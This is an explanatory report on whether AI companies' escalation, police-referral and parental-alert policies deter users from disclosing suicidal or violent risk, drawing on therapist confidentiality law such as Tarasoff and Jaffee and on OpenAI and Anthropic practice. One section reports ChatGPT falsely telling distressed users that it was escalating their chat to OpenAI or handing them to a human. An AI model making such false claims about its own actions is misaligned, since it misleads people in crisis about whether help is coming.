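# Do AI escalation and reporting policies deter users from disclosing risk?

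## How could a reporting policy stop people from disclosing risk?

People tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about suicidal thoughts, violence they have suffered and sometimes violence they are considering. The companies that run these assistants have begun to act on some of those conversations. Software may flag a message, an employee may read it, and the company may then contact a parent, a crisis service or the police. An *escalation* is any step that takes a conversation beyond the user and the assistant, from human review to a call to the police. Escalation may save a life, but it may also lead users to keep quiet, and then nobody learns that they are in danger. Therapists, doctors and teachers have worked under similar rules for decades, so much of the relevant evidence comes from their work.

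*Disclosure of risk* means telling a person or an AI assistant about a danger to oneself or others, or about abuse one has suffered or committed. A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back speech that is lawful, or that would help them, because they fear the consequences. *Displacement* occurs when people disclose somewhere else instead of staying silent, such as to a friend, another service, or a private model on their own computer.

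### Why professionals promise confidentiality

Doctors have no test that reveals a plan for suicide the way an X-ray reveals a broken wrist. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed a man while on duty, then attended about fifty counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family sued and sought the social worker's notes. The Court refused to give them the notes, reasoning that a physician can often work from an examination and test results, while psychotherapy needs a patient who talks frankly. It created a privilege that keeps these conversations out of evidence in federal courts.

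The majority held that without the privilege, these conversations would "surely be chilled", and much of the evidence that litigants hope for would never exist, so courts would gain little from opening the notes. Any reporting rule faces the same problem. A law that requires therapists to report threats produces no warnings if patients stop mentioning them.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, rejected the claim that patients need the privilege before they will talk. He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice without it. He doubted that many people seeking counselling think about litigation, and complained that the majority had no evidence that they do. He had a point, because the majority based its claim about deterrence on studies collected in briefs from the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association, whose members had a stake in the result. Scalia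 also distinguished between how many people hold back for fear of exposure and how many of those would speak if the rule changed.

Even the majority said that the privilege must give way when only disclosure by the therapist can avert a serious threat of harm. Professionals work with *limits of confidentiality*, the stated exceptions under which they will pass on what a client says. The Court noted that an ethical therapist explains these at the outset. A client therefore hears the exceptions before saying anything that might trigger one.

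A disclosure is valuable because of the help that follows. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey about telling mental health professionals of suicidal thoughts, 29.8% of the young respondents said they had spoken up because they feared the thoughts would not go away and wanted help to manage them. Telling an AI assistant is less certain to lead to help. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them, but those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.0). These are correlations between self-reports, so they cannot establish causation, but they are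 a reason not to assume that every disclosure withheld from an assistant would have led to help.

### What the rules require

*Mandatory reporting* is a legal duty to tell an authority about certain facts, most often suspected child abuse. In the United States, state laws name the professions that must report (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect*, 2023). The Office for Victims of Crime's *Who is considered a mandatory reporter of child abuse* lists school staff, health workers, social workers and mental health professionals among the usual ones. If a pupil tells a teacher that her stepfather beats her, the teacher must report it, even if neither of them wants that. In some countries the duty covers more people. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* (John, Mani and Jose, 2026) compares five countries and describes India's regime as the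 strictest, with everyone, including therapists, required to report suspected child sexual abuse or face punishment.

A *duty to warn*, also called a duty to protect, arises when a patient threatens serious violence. If a man tells his therapist that he is going to kill his former girlfriend, the therapist must take steps to protect her, such as warning her. *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), notes that states differ on whether a warning is required or only allowed. HHS explains elsewhere that the duty comes from professional ethics, state law and court decisions such as *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

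Under *permitted reporting*, the law lets a professional decide whether to pass information on, a choice that a teacher with a mandatory duty doesn't have. HIPAA, the US federal law on medical privacy, works this way for serious and imminent threats. An everyday British example is a patient who is no longer fit to drive but refuses to stop. In *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, allows them to report without consent when silence may expose other people to death or serious harm. They must first weigh, among other things, the patient's future engagement with treatment and the damage to trust if the public comes to think that doctors readily pass information on. British doctors are therefore supposed to consider the chilling effect in each decision.

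Whether the police are involved is separate from whether the law requires a report. A report of child abuse may go to a social worker, and a therapist may fulfil a duty to warn by phoning the intended victim. A crisis-line worker who sends officers to a caller's flat without the caller's consent (an *active rescue*) may have no legal obligation to do so. To the person who disclosed the risk, police involvement probably matters more than whether the law required it.

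Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI companies' disclosures in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* An *alert* goes to a parent, a contact the user has chosen or a crisis service, and leads mainly to care. A *proactive referral*, in which the company notifies the police or another authority without being asked, can turn the conversation into evidence. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. It permits but does not require them to report threats and other emergencies, so companies largely set their own rules for those cases.

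### Four links between a rule and a silence

A rule that nobody has heard of deters nobody. For a policy to keep someone from speaking, four things must hold:

1. **Knowledge.** The person knows, or at least suspects, that there is a rule.
2. **Coverage.** The person believes that it applies to what they would say.
3. **Fear.** The person dreads the consequence.
4. **Preference.** The person values silence, or another outlet, more than the help that speaking might bring.

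A policy deters someone only if every step happens, so the shares of people at each step multiply. As an invented example, imagine that 1,000 users would tell an assistant about a danger if it had no reporting policy. If 40% know of the policy, half of those think it covers them, half of those fear the result, and 30% of those who fear it prefer to say nothing, the policy deters 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30 people. If any one share were zero, it would deter no one. The overall rate of 3% can mislead, though, because those 30 people might be the ones in greatest danger.

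A student who thinks about suicide but has no plan might hide this from her university counsellor, who will call an ambulance if a client is about to make an attempt. She has heard of the rule, assumes that any mention of suicide triggers it, and dreads hospital, so she talks about exams instead. She would talk about suicide if she had never heard of the rule, if the counsellor had explained that thoughts without a plan do not lead to an ambulance, or if a night in hospital sounded like a relief. She might also talk about it despite being very frightened, because the nights have become unbearable and she trusts nobody else.

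A reporting policy can deter people who don't know what it says, because they act on what they believe about it, and a vague belief can cover far more than the actual rule does. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) ran online focus groups with 30 US young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. One, a student away from their home state, was "very hesitant to be completely honest" with a university counsellor, not knowing what the counsellor would do or what the local reporting laws were. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point about legal protection for confidentiality in *Jaffee*, repeating that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

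In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, a study of clinicians with military-affiliated clients, therapists described explaining early on that suicidal thoughts do not by themselves lead to hospitalization, and what level of danger would. The level of danger at which a professional or company decides to act is called a *referral threshold*. A high threshold gives fewer people reason to hold back, but only if they know what it is. Cheon and colleagues found that none of six major US AI companies publishes the specific facts that decide a referral.

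Explaining a reporting policy helps less when a person's fear of it is accurate. Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of talking to a family doctor about suicide, worried that the doctor would call an ambulance, tell their parents or have them detained under the Mental Health Act. One of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents had nobody to look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if she was admitted to hospital. Having someone to stay with him might make her more willing to disclose risk, but a clearer privacy notice would not.

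People often keep quiet about risk for reasons unrelated to reporting. In the same survey, 62.4% said they had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, while 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' focus groups also cited cost, stigma and having been brushed off before. The effect of a policy is the difference between what people disclose with it and what the same people would have disclosed without it, so people who would have kept quiet anyway should not be counted as deterred.

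### What people do when they are afraid to speak

The General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* warns that patients who expect a doctor to pass on their information may stay away, or may come and under-report their symptoms. Under-reporting may be harder to notice than a cancelled appointment. For example, a person with a suicide plan might say only that they have been feeling a bit low. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper on suicide care, describes patients who attend every session and complete a safety plan while hiding their intent. With an AI assistant, software that looks for explicit statements could miss the same understatement.

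Displacement is harder to judge because the harm depends on whom the person tells instead. A friend who drives someone to hospital may do better than the therapist would have, while a private model may involve no human. Some of what people now tell AI assistants has probably already been displaced from professionals. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they turned to AI partly because they feared the results of telling a professional. Displacement need not mean leaving care, since a client can keep seeing a therapist and take one subject elsewhere, and 71.3% of the sample were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The survey cannot show how common displacement is, because everyone in it had used AI for support.

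Some people disclose risk because they want someone to come. Participants in the survey ranked six ways an AI might answer a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Connecting the user to a human immediately came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. A visible escalation policy might therefore encourage the first group to disclose and deter the second. The split was related to risk. On a scale where positive scores favour crisis resources or a hand-off over continued conversation, participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk +0.07. The participants at highest risk were thus about evenly balanced, rather than hostile to a hand-off. The question also concerned a human helper, which is very different from a police visit.

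### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that reporting rules stop people from disclosing risk varies widely in quality. The most common kind is *stated intentions*, meaning what people say they would do or why they say they kept quiet. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% gave concern that the professional would not keep suicidal thoughts confidential as a reason for not disclosing them. Such answers are useful for learning how a policy might deter people and what exactly they fear, but they are a poor guide to how often that fear prevents disclosure. Ghosh and colleagues caution that their participants gave stated preferences, not demonstrated ones, and a person who says in a survey that they would never disclose may well do so in a crisis.

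*Professionals' impressions* draw on many more conversations than any one patient has had. A therapist can describe how a client changes the subject after hearing about the limits of confidentiality. But therapists never meet the people who stayed away, and they cannot count the clients who successfully hid something from them. Therapists may also have their own reasons for wanting fewer legal duties. Articles by advocates of reform also need careful reading. John and colleagues conclude from three illustrative cases that strict mandates suppress help-seeking, but in one of those cases a London therapist used the discretion allowed by British rules and reported nobody.

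*Observed disclosure* means counting what people actually disclose under different rules, for instance by giving some clients a fuller warning than others and comparing what they say. This is the most direct test of a chilling effect. Direct evidence about AI referrals is lacking, so Cheon and colleagues cite research on surveillance as an analogy. In one survey, most respondents said that government monitoring would make them more careful about what they search for. Another study found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Unlike the survey, the Wikipedia study measured behaviour, but reading an encyclopedia is different from confiding in someone. Even when a fall in disclosure is well measured, a count from one clinic or one assistant can't show whether people kept quiet or confided elsewhere.

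*Outcomes*, such as suicides, killings and assaults, are what a policy exists to change. They reflect both the harm that reports prevent and the harm that follows when people stop talking, so it is hard to tell from them how a policy works. If deaths stay level after a new rule, the rule may have done nothing, or it may have prevented some deaths and caused about as many. Suicides and homicides are also rare enough that a study needs data from whole states over several years to detect a modest change, and policing, access to guns and the supply of mental health care change during that time too.

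## What do AI companies do now when a user discloses a risk?

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is going to shoot his former boss. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to help him plan it, and runs software that scans conversations for signs of violence. An OpenAI employee may then read his message and pass it to the police. OpenAI has published more about these steps than its main competitors have. Since August 2025, it has added new kinds of alert and loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

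### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with software looking for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the message and the conversation around it, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The context matters because a novelist's murder scene may contain the same words as a real threat. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a fuller investigation.

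When OpenAI bans a user, it closes the account, looks for the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban. OpenAI does not report most bans for violence to anyone else. Staff investigate only a limited number of cases and rate the overall risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

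All of this depends on people reading flagged chats quickly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Even when the software catches a user's disclosure of danger, hours or days may therefore pass before anyone decides what to do.

OpenAI is also adding a consequence that doesn't require a reviewer. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. That could hinder someone planning an attack, but it could also cut off a person who has violent thoughts and wants help resisting them.

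### Who hears about which danger

OpenAI sends different dangers to different people:

| What OpenAI finds | Whom it may tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| An adult planning to harm others | Police | Staff see an imminent and credible risk |
| A teenager planning to harm others | Police, and a parent with a linked account | Police as for adults; the parent if OpenAI bans the account over violence |
| An adult at risk of suicide or self-harm | A trusted contact, if the user has named one | Reviewers see a serious safety concern |
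| A teenager at risk of suicide or self-harm | A parent with a linked account | Reviewers see signs of acute distress |
| Child sexual abuse material | The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police | OpenAI finds apparent material |

Reports of child sexual abuse material are by far the most common. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company also bans users who try to get its models to write stories that sexualise children, and reports them when apparent abuse material is involved. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a gentler measure, messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

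OpenAI probably does not refer adults' self-harm cases to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 description of its process mentions police referrals only for harm to others. Cheon and colleagues, who collected OpenAI's policies in October 2026, treated the earlier statement as still in force because the later one did not change it. However, the word "currently" does not commit OpenAI to continuing this practice, and its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments to protect users' safety.

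Teenagers have less assurance. When OpenAI launched alerts to parents, it wrote that it was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services. Fox News quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. A 15-year-old who has read both statements could reasonably fear that telling ChatGPT about a suicide plan might bring police to their home.

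### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent may receive an email, text message or phone notification if reviewers see signs of acute distress. The parent cannot read the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists a ban for conversations about violence as a second trigger for alerts. Constantin dates this trigger to July 2026.

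In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional notification feature for adults who use ChatGPT. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send a notice, aiming to do so within an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but does not include the chat.

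This design addresses several of the fears that keep people from disclosing risk. The user chooses the contact, knows in advance that the contact may be alerted, and can remove them at any time. But the police could still become involved. In its sample notice, OpenAI advises contacts to call emergency services or a crisis helpline if they are worried about immediate safety, and a frightened contact who cannot reach the user may well call 911.

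The alerts for parents have done badly in testing. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, October 8, 2026) reported the results of tests by Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families. The group's own account, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes two sets of tests.

In the first, testers opened more than a dozen accounts, giving teenage ages, and linked each one to a parent. They posed as four invented teenagers, including a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who asks how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

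The second set used accounts on which testers had discussed mental health for weeks, and produced four alerts:

| | Before the teen version launched | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need crisis resources | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within an hour |

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts often fail. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, but still produced no alerts. However, the new accounts were also on the free tier, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so history was not the only difference. The lack of repeat alerts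 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have decided that one warning to a parent is enough.

An unreliable alert to parents may be the worst arrangement for disclosure, because a teenager who has heard that ChatGPT tells parents may hide suicidal thoughts from it, while one who discloses them may get no help from a parent. Some parents are also unsafe to tell. In one message, the testers wrote that the girl's father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

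Other companies have chosen different thresholds. Meta introduced its own parental alerts in July 2026. In policy wording quoted by Cheon and colleagues, Meta says that staff check each flagged chat before an alert goes out, and that if a teenager's intent is ambiguous, the company will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent. This approach should miss fewer teenagers in danger but produce more alerts about teenagers who were joking or quoting a song.

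### How Tumbler Ridge changed police referrals

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account whose owner had been discussing gun violence. The company did not notify the police because it had found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had reviewed it, but the company did not call the police because the account did not meet its threshold for referral. Later that month OpenAI wrote to Canada's minister for AI that it had made its criteria more flexible. By April it said publicly that it might refer a user who had not explicitly discussed a target, a weapon or a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent and credible violence. Its wording also became firmer, from saying in August 2025 that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police to saying in April 2026 that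 "we notify law enforcement".

A user might write, over several weeks, that he cannot stop thinking about hurting people at work, without naming anyone or mentioning a gun. Under its older approach, OpenAI would have had little reason to report him. Under the newer one, the decision depends on how reviewers interpret the pattern, which he cannot predict. Cheon and colleagues warn that the change may lead OpenAI to refer people for what they might do, even when their conversations reveal no plan. The change might also help identify an attacker who keeps the details to himself. Whether referrals prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks is a separate question, but a vaguer threshold gives more people reason to think it covers them.

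OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement on October 30, 2026. The company made more than 200 between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or any earlier figure for comparison.

OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, so there was roughly one referral for every five million users. An ordinary user's chance of being referred is therefore tiny. The chance is much higher for someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to hurt another person, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it without knowing how many people say such things. The police also now seem to hear about emergencies from OpenAI more often than they ask the company about them. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first six months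 of 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the next three months.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Counting back 54 days from his release puts the arrest at about June 20, so the referral apparently came before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

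OpenAI has promised to publish more information in a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report covering July to December 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. Readers will not be able to estimate the share of false positives unless they know how many cases reviewers considered and what happened after each referral.

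### The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also contacted the police. *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from September 2026. According to the arrest report, a woman wrote to Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and told the police.

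Deputies arrested her at home. Court records list a felony charge, dated September 30, under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". Tom's Hardware counted hers as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. Anthropic also contacted police in San Francisco in 2026.

If the allegations are true, the Florida referral would meet a fairly strict threshold, since the woman named a target and claimed to have a weapon. The criminal charge is harder to assess because, as Cheon and colleagues note, some laws against threats require that the threat reach another person, or at least that another person could see it. It is unsettled whether words typed only to a chatbot count. If she did think of Claude as a diary, she may not have expected anyone to read what she typed.

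The case may affect people who would never threaten a sheriff. "Users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous," the sheriff said in a statement. Many people will have learned from coverage of the case that Claude conversations can reach the police, but fewer will remember that it involved a gun. Someone who wants to confess to a violent fantasy they don't intend to act on could easily conclude that their conversation would reach the police too.

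### What six companies publish

Cheon and colleagues examined what users would find if they looked up the rules before disclosing a risk. They analysed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices.

They first drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based largely on three sets of US rules: HIPAA, the federal law on emergency disclosures by communications companies, and California's rules for psychotherapists. A criterion is "required" if all three sets include it, as they do the criterion that the harm must be serious. Only the California rules call for an identifiable target, so that criterion is "presumptive", meaning companies should insist on it except under narrow exceptions published in advance. Imminence is also presumptive, because a company that always insisted on it would miss a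 user who has bought a weapon and scouted a building but set no date.

Under the other criteria, a person must review the case based on facts in the conversation, and the company must publish which facts count. The company should share no more information than necessary and tell users about its procedures. The researchers also recommend keeping self-harm cases away from the police and telling the user about a referral once the danger has passed. The last criterion is that governments should separately control the use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself.

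Three of the researchers then separately judged each company on eight points, making 48 judgments each. All three agreed on 40 of the 48 in the first round and 41 in the last, and the majority decided the rest. This agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but they wrote the criteria themselves and worked from the same guidelines, so other people might choose different criteria.

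| Company | Risks that may lead to disclosure | States that a person decides on referrals? | Names police or government as a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | Yes |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud, suspicious activity and threats to property | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | Yes |
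| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | No |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | No | No |

OpenAI compares best with the other companies only if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to cases of violence against others. The privacy policy, which was updated later, still allows the company to share data with governments for purposes that include protecting property. OpenAI has not stated which document prevails. The researchers gave priority to the notice because it is more specific, but if the privacy policy prevails, no company has a narrow rule.

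None of the six companies requires an identifiable target before referring a user, and none promises to tell users that it has referred them. Five have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data. A user whom a company reports on its own initiative may therefore get less notice than one whose records the police request, and may first learn of the referral when officers arrive.

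Company practice can be better than the published policy. The Florida arrest report describes a human review before the referral, which Anthropic's documents do not mention. That may reassure a researcher, but a user deciding whether to type something can rely only on the documents and the news.

### What the law requires and permits

Companies make most of these choices themselves, because US federal law requires very little. Its clearest rule is that a company with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whether or not any child is in immediate danger. This duty is narrower than a teacher's duty to report abuse. It does not apply if a pupil tells ChatGPT that her stepfather beats her, because she has not shared any sexual abuse material.

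The law that comes closest to covering threats of violence is the Stored Communications Act, which protects emails and other messages that companies hold. Police usually need a warrant to read them. But a company may give messages to the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act doesn't require the company to do so. Congress wrote the Act for messages between people, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether it applies to conversations with a chatbot.

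AI companies also lack a therapist's professional duty of confidentiality, so a company that reports a threat is mostly following terms it wrote itself rather than making an exception to a promise, as a therapist would be. Some legal scholars want to give AI companies a duty to warn modelled on *Tarasoff*, which would leave less to the companies' discretion.

State laws have so far focused on suicide. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including showing them where to get help from a crisis service. Neither law requires the company to give the user's name to the police. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many of these referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Laws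 of this kind should deter few people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, because they don't require companies to report individual users to anyone.

### When a chatbot invents an escalation

Some users believe a company has escalated their conversation because the chatbot told them so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described one example in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe over three weeks of talking to ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he realised that he had not, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

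In another case, Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, killed himself in July 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that November. In one chat, ChatGPT told him that it was letting a human take over. When he asked whether it could do that, it said it could not.

A false claim of this kind can lead a person who wants help to stop looking for it because they think someone is on the way. It can also cause someone who fears the police to stop talking or delete the app over a report that nobody made. Either could happen even if OpenAI's written policy were clear, because a user in crisis is more likely to believe the chatbot than to read the policy.

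## Did duty-to-warn rules change what patients tell therapists?

Duty-to-warn rules changed how therapists work, but it is harder to establish whether they made patients say less. Most of the evidence is therapists' accounts of what they noticed, and the best-known study of outcomes measured homicides rather than disclosures. Some patients probably do hold back when they learn that a therapist may pass on what they say, but there is no good estimate of how many do, or how many of those are dangerous.

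### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student, met Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, California, in the autumn of 1968. In *Where the Public Peril Begins*, Buckner and Firestone (2000) use court records to reconstruct what followed. She kissed him on New Year's Eve, which he took as the start of a serious relationship. When she told him she wasn't interested, he became depressed, neglected his studies and talked to a friend about killing her. In the summer of 1969, while she was in Brazil, he began seeing a therapist at the university hospital.

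At his ninth session, on August 18, Poddar told the psychologist Lawrence Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came home. He did not name Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. Moore asked the campus police to pick Poddar up so that a hospital could hold him for observation. The officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

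Both sides of the later argument can cite this case. A warning might have saved Tarasoff's life, and Moore could have given one only because Poddar had confided in him. But Poddar stopped going to therapy. The California Supreme Court wrote that he stopped right after the police detained him, while the records of his criminal trial suggest he stopped in October. If the detention drove him away, his therapist was not seeing him during the two months before the killing.

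Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In its first ruling, in 1974, the California Supreme Court held that the therapists had a duty to warn her. It also held that the police might be liable, on the theory that their bungled attempt to detain Poddar had deterred him from continuing therapy and so added to the danger. That theory involved a kind of chilling effect, but one caused by the detention rather than by the duty to warn.

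Psychiatric and psychological associations protested, and the Supreme Court of California, unusually, reheard the case. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the second ruling, released the police from liability and reworded the therapists' duty. A therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or doing something else. The majority accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved.

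The ruling bound only California, but courts and legislatures in other states soon wrote their own versions, which differed considerably. A federal court in Nebraska let a case go ahead even though the patient had never threatened a specific person. A Vermont court extended the duty to cover a patient's plan to burn down a barn. Virginia's supreme court declined to impose a duty in a case about a patient who had admitted himself to hospital. In 1985, California passed a law that limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim and let therapists meet it by trying to reach both the victim and the police. Studies of the effect of "the *Tarasoff* rule" therefore need to specify which version they are measuring.

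### Why critics expected patients to fall silent

Justice Clark, who dissented in 1976, predicted that some people who needed treatment would not seek it, that others would come but withhold what the therapist needed to hear, and that patients who did speak would lose trust in a therapist who then betrayed them. He also argued that few patients ever become violent but a great many make threats in therapy, so a duty triggered by threats would disturb the treatment of far more people than it could stop from committing violence. Some patients would become violent because their treatment had failed, and Clark expected "a net increase in violence". The psychiatrist Alan Stone made much the same forecast in the *Harvard Law Review* that year.

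John Fleming and Bruce Maximov, whose law review article the majority relied on, suggested by contrast that the rule might attract some patients. A man who is frightened of what he may do might go to a therapist precisely because the therapist would tell someone. Buckner and Firestone find this treatment of the problem "somewhat cavalier". Fleming and Maximov seem to have had no data on how many such patients there are, and Clark had none on how many would be deterred.

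Patients did not have complete confidentiality before *Tarasoff*, though Clark wrote as if they had. The American Medical Association's ethical code already let doctors break a confidence to protect the patient or the community. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites an earlier survey by Toni Wise (1978) in which half of the therapists who treated potentially dangerous patients had warned a victim, a victim's family or the police at least once before the ruling. After *Tarasoff*, therapists could be sued for not giving warnings that had previously been optional. That is a smaller change than the one Clark described, and it may have been hard for patients to notice.

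### What therapists changed

Three surveys asked therapists about the 1976 ruling. Wise ran the first about a year later. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984) surveyed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas, inside and outside California. They asked what each therapist had done in the most recent relevant case, to discourage flattering answers. In January 1987, Rosenhan and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to about 1,850 Californian psychiatrists and psychologists and got 872 back (about 48%). Some came from retired therapists who left most of the questions blank.

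The first and last of these surveys asked several similar questions ten years apart:

| | Wise, about 1977 | Rosenhan and colleagues, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| More afraid of being sued | 55.7% | 49% |
| Focus more often on whether patients are dangerous | 26.8% | 37% |
| Consult other professionals more | 32.9% | 41% |
| Keep records differently | 28.1% | 32% |
| Think confidentiality should never be broken | 26% | 8% |
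| Have warned a potential victim | 16.7% (before the ruling) | 39% (since the ruling) |

Different therapists answered each survey, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The rise in warnings is large, though, and fits Givelber and colleagues' finding that therapists' willingness to issue warnings grew more in California than elsewhere between 1975 and 1980. Over the same period, therapists everywhere became more willing to act to protect victims.

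These answers concern therapists' own conduct, which they are in a good position to report. Changes in that conduct also make the number of threats recorded in therapists' notes a poor measure of what patients disclose. If a therapist asks about violence more often, pays more attention to minor threats (as 32% said they did in 1987) and writes more down, recorded threats can rise while patients volunteer less. Recorded threats can also fall because therapists ask less. In Wise's survey, 16% of therapists said the ruling had led them to avoid exploring whether patients were dangerous. Their patients might have been willing to talk about a violent fantasy but never been asked.

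Some therapists turned potentially dangerous patients away before a first session. About 46% of the 1987 respondents said they avoided counselling people they considered potentially dangerous, and 40.3% of those who explained why gave fear of *Tarasoff* liability as at least part of the reason. Together these figures imply that a little under a fifth of therapists avoided such patients partly because of the ruling. Their fear was out of proportion to the number of lawsuits, since only two of the 872 respondents had been sued under *Tarasoff*. Turning patients away still prevented disclosures, but not because the patients feared being reported.

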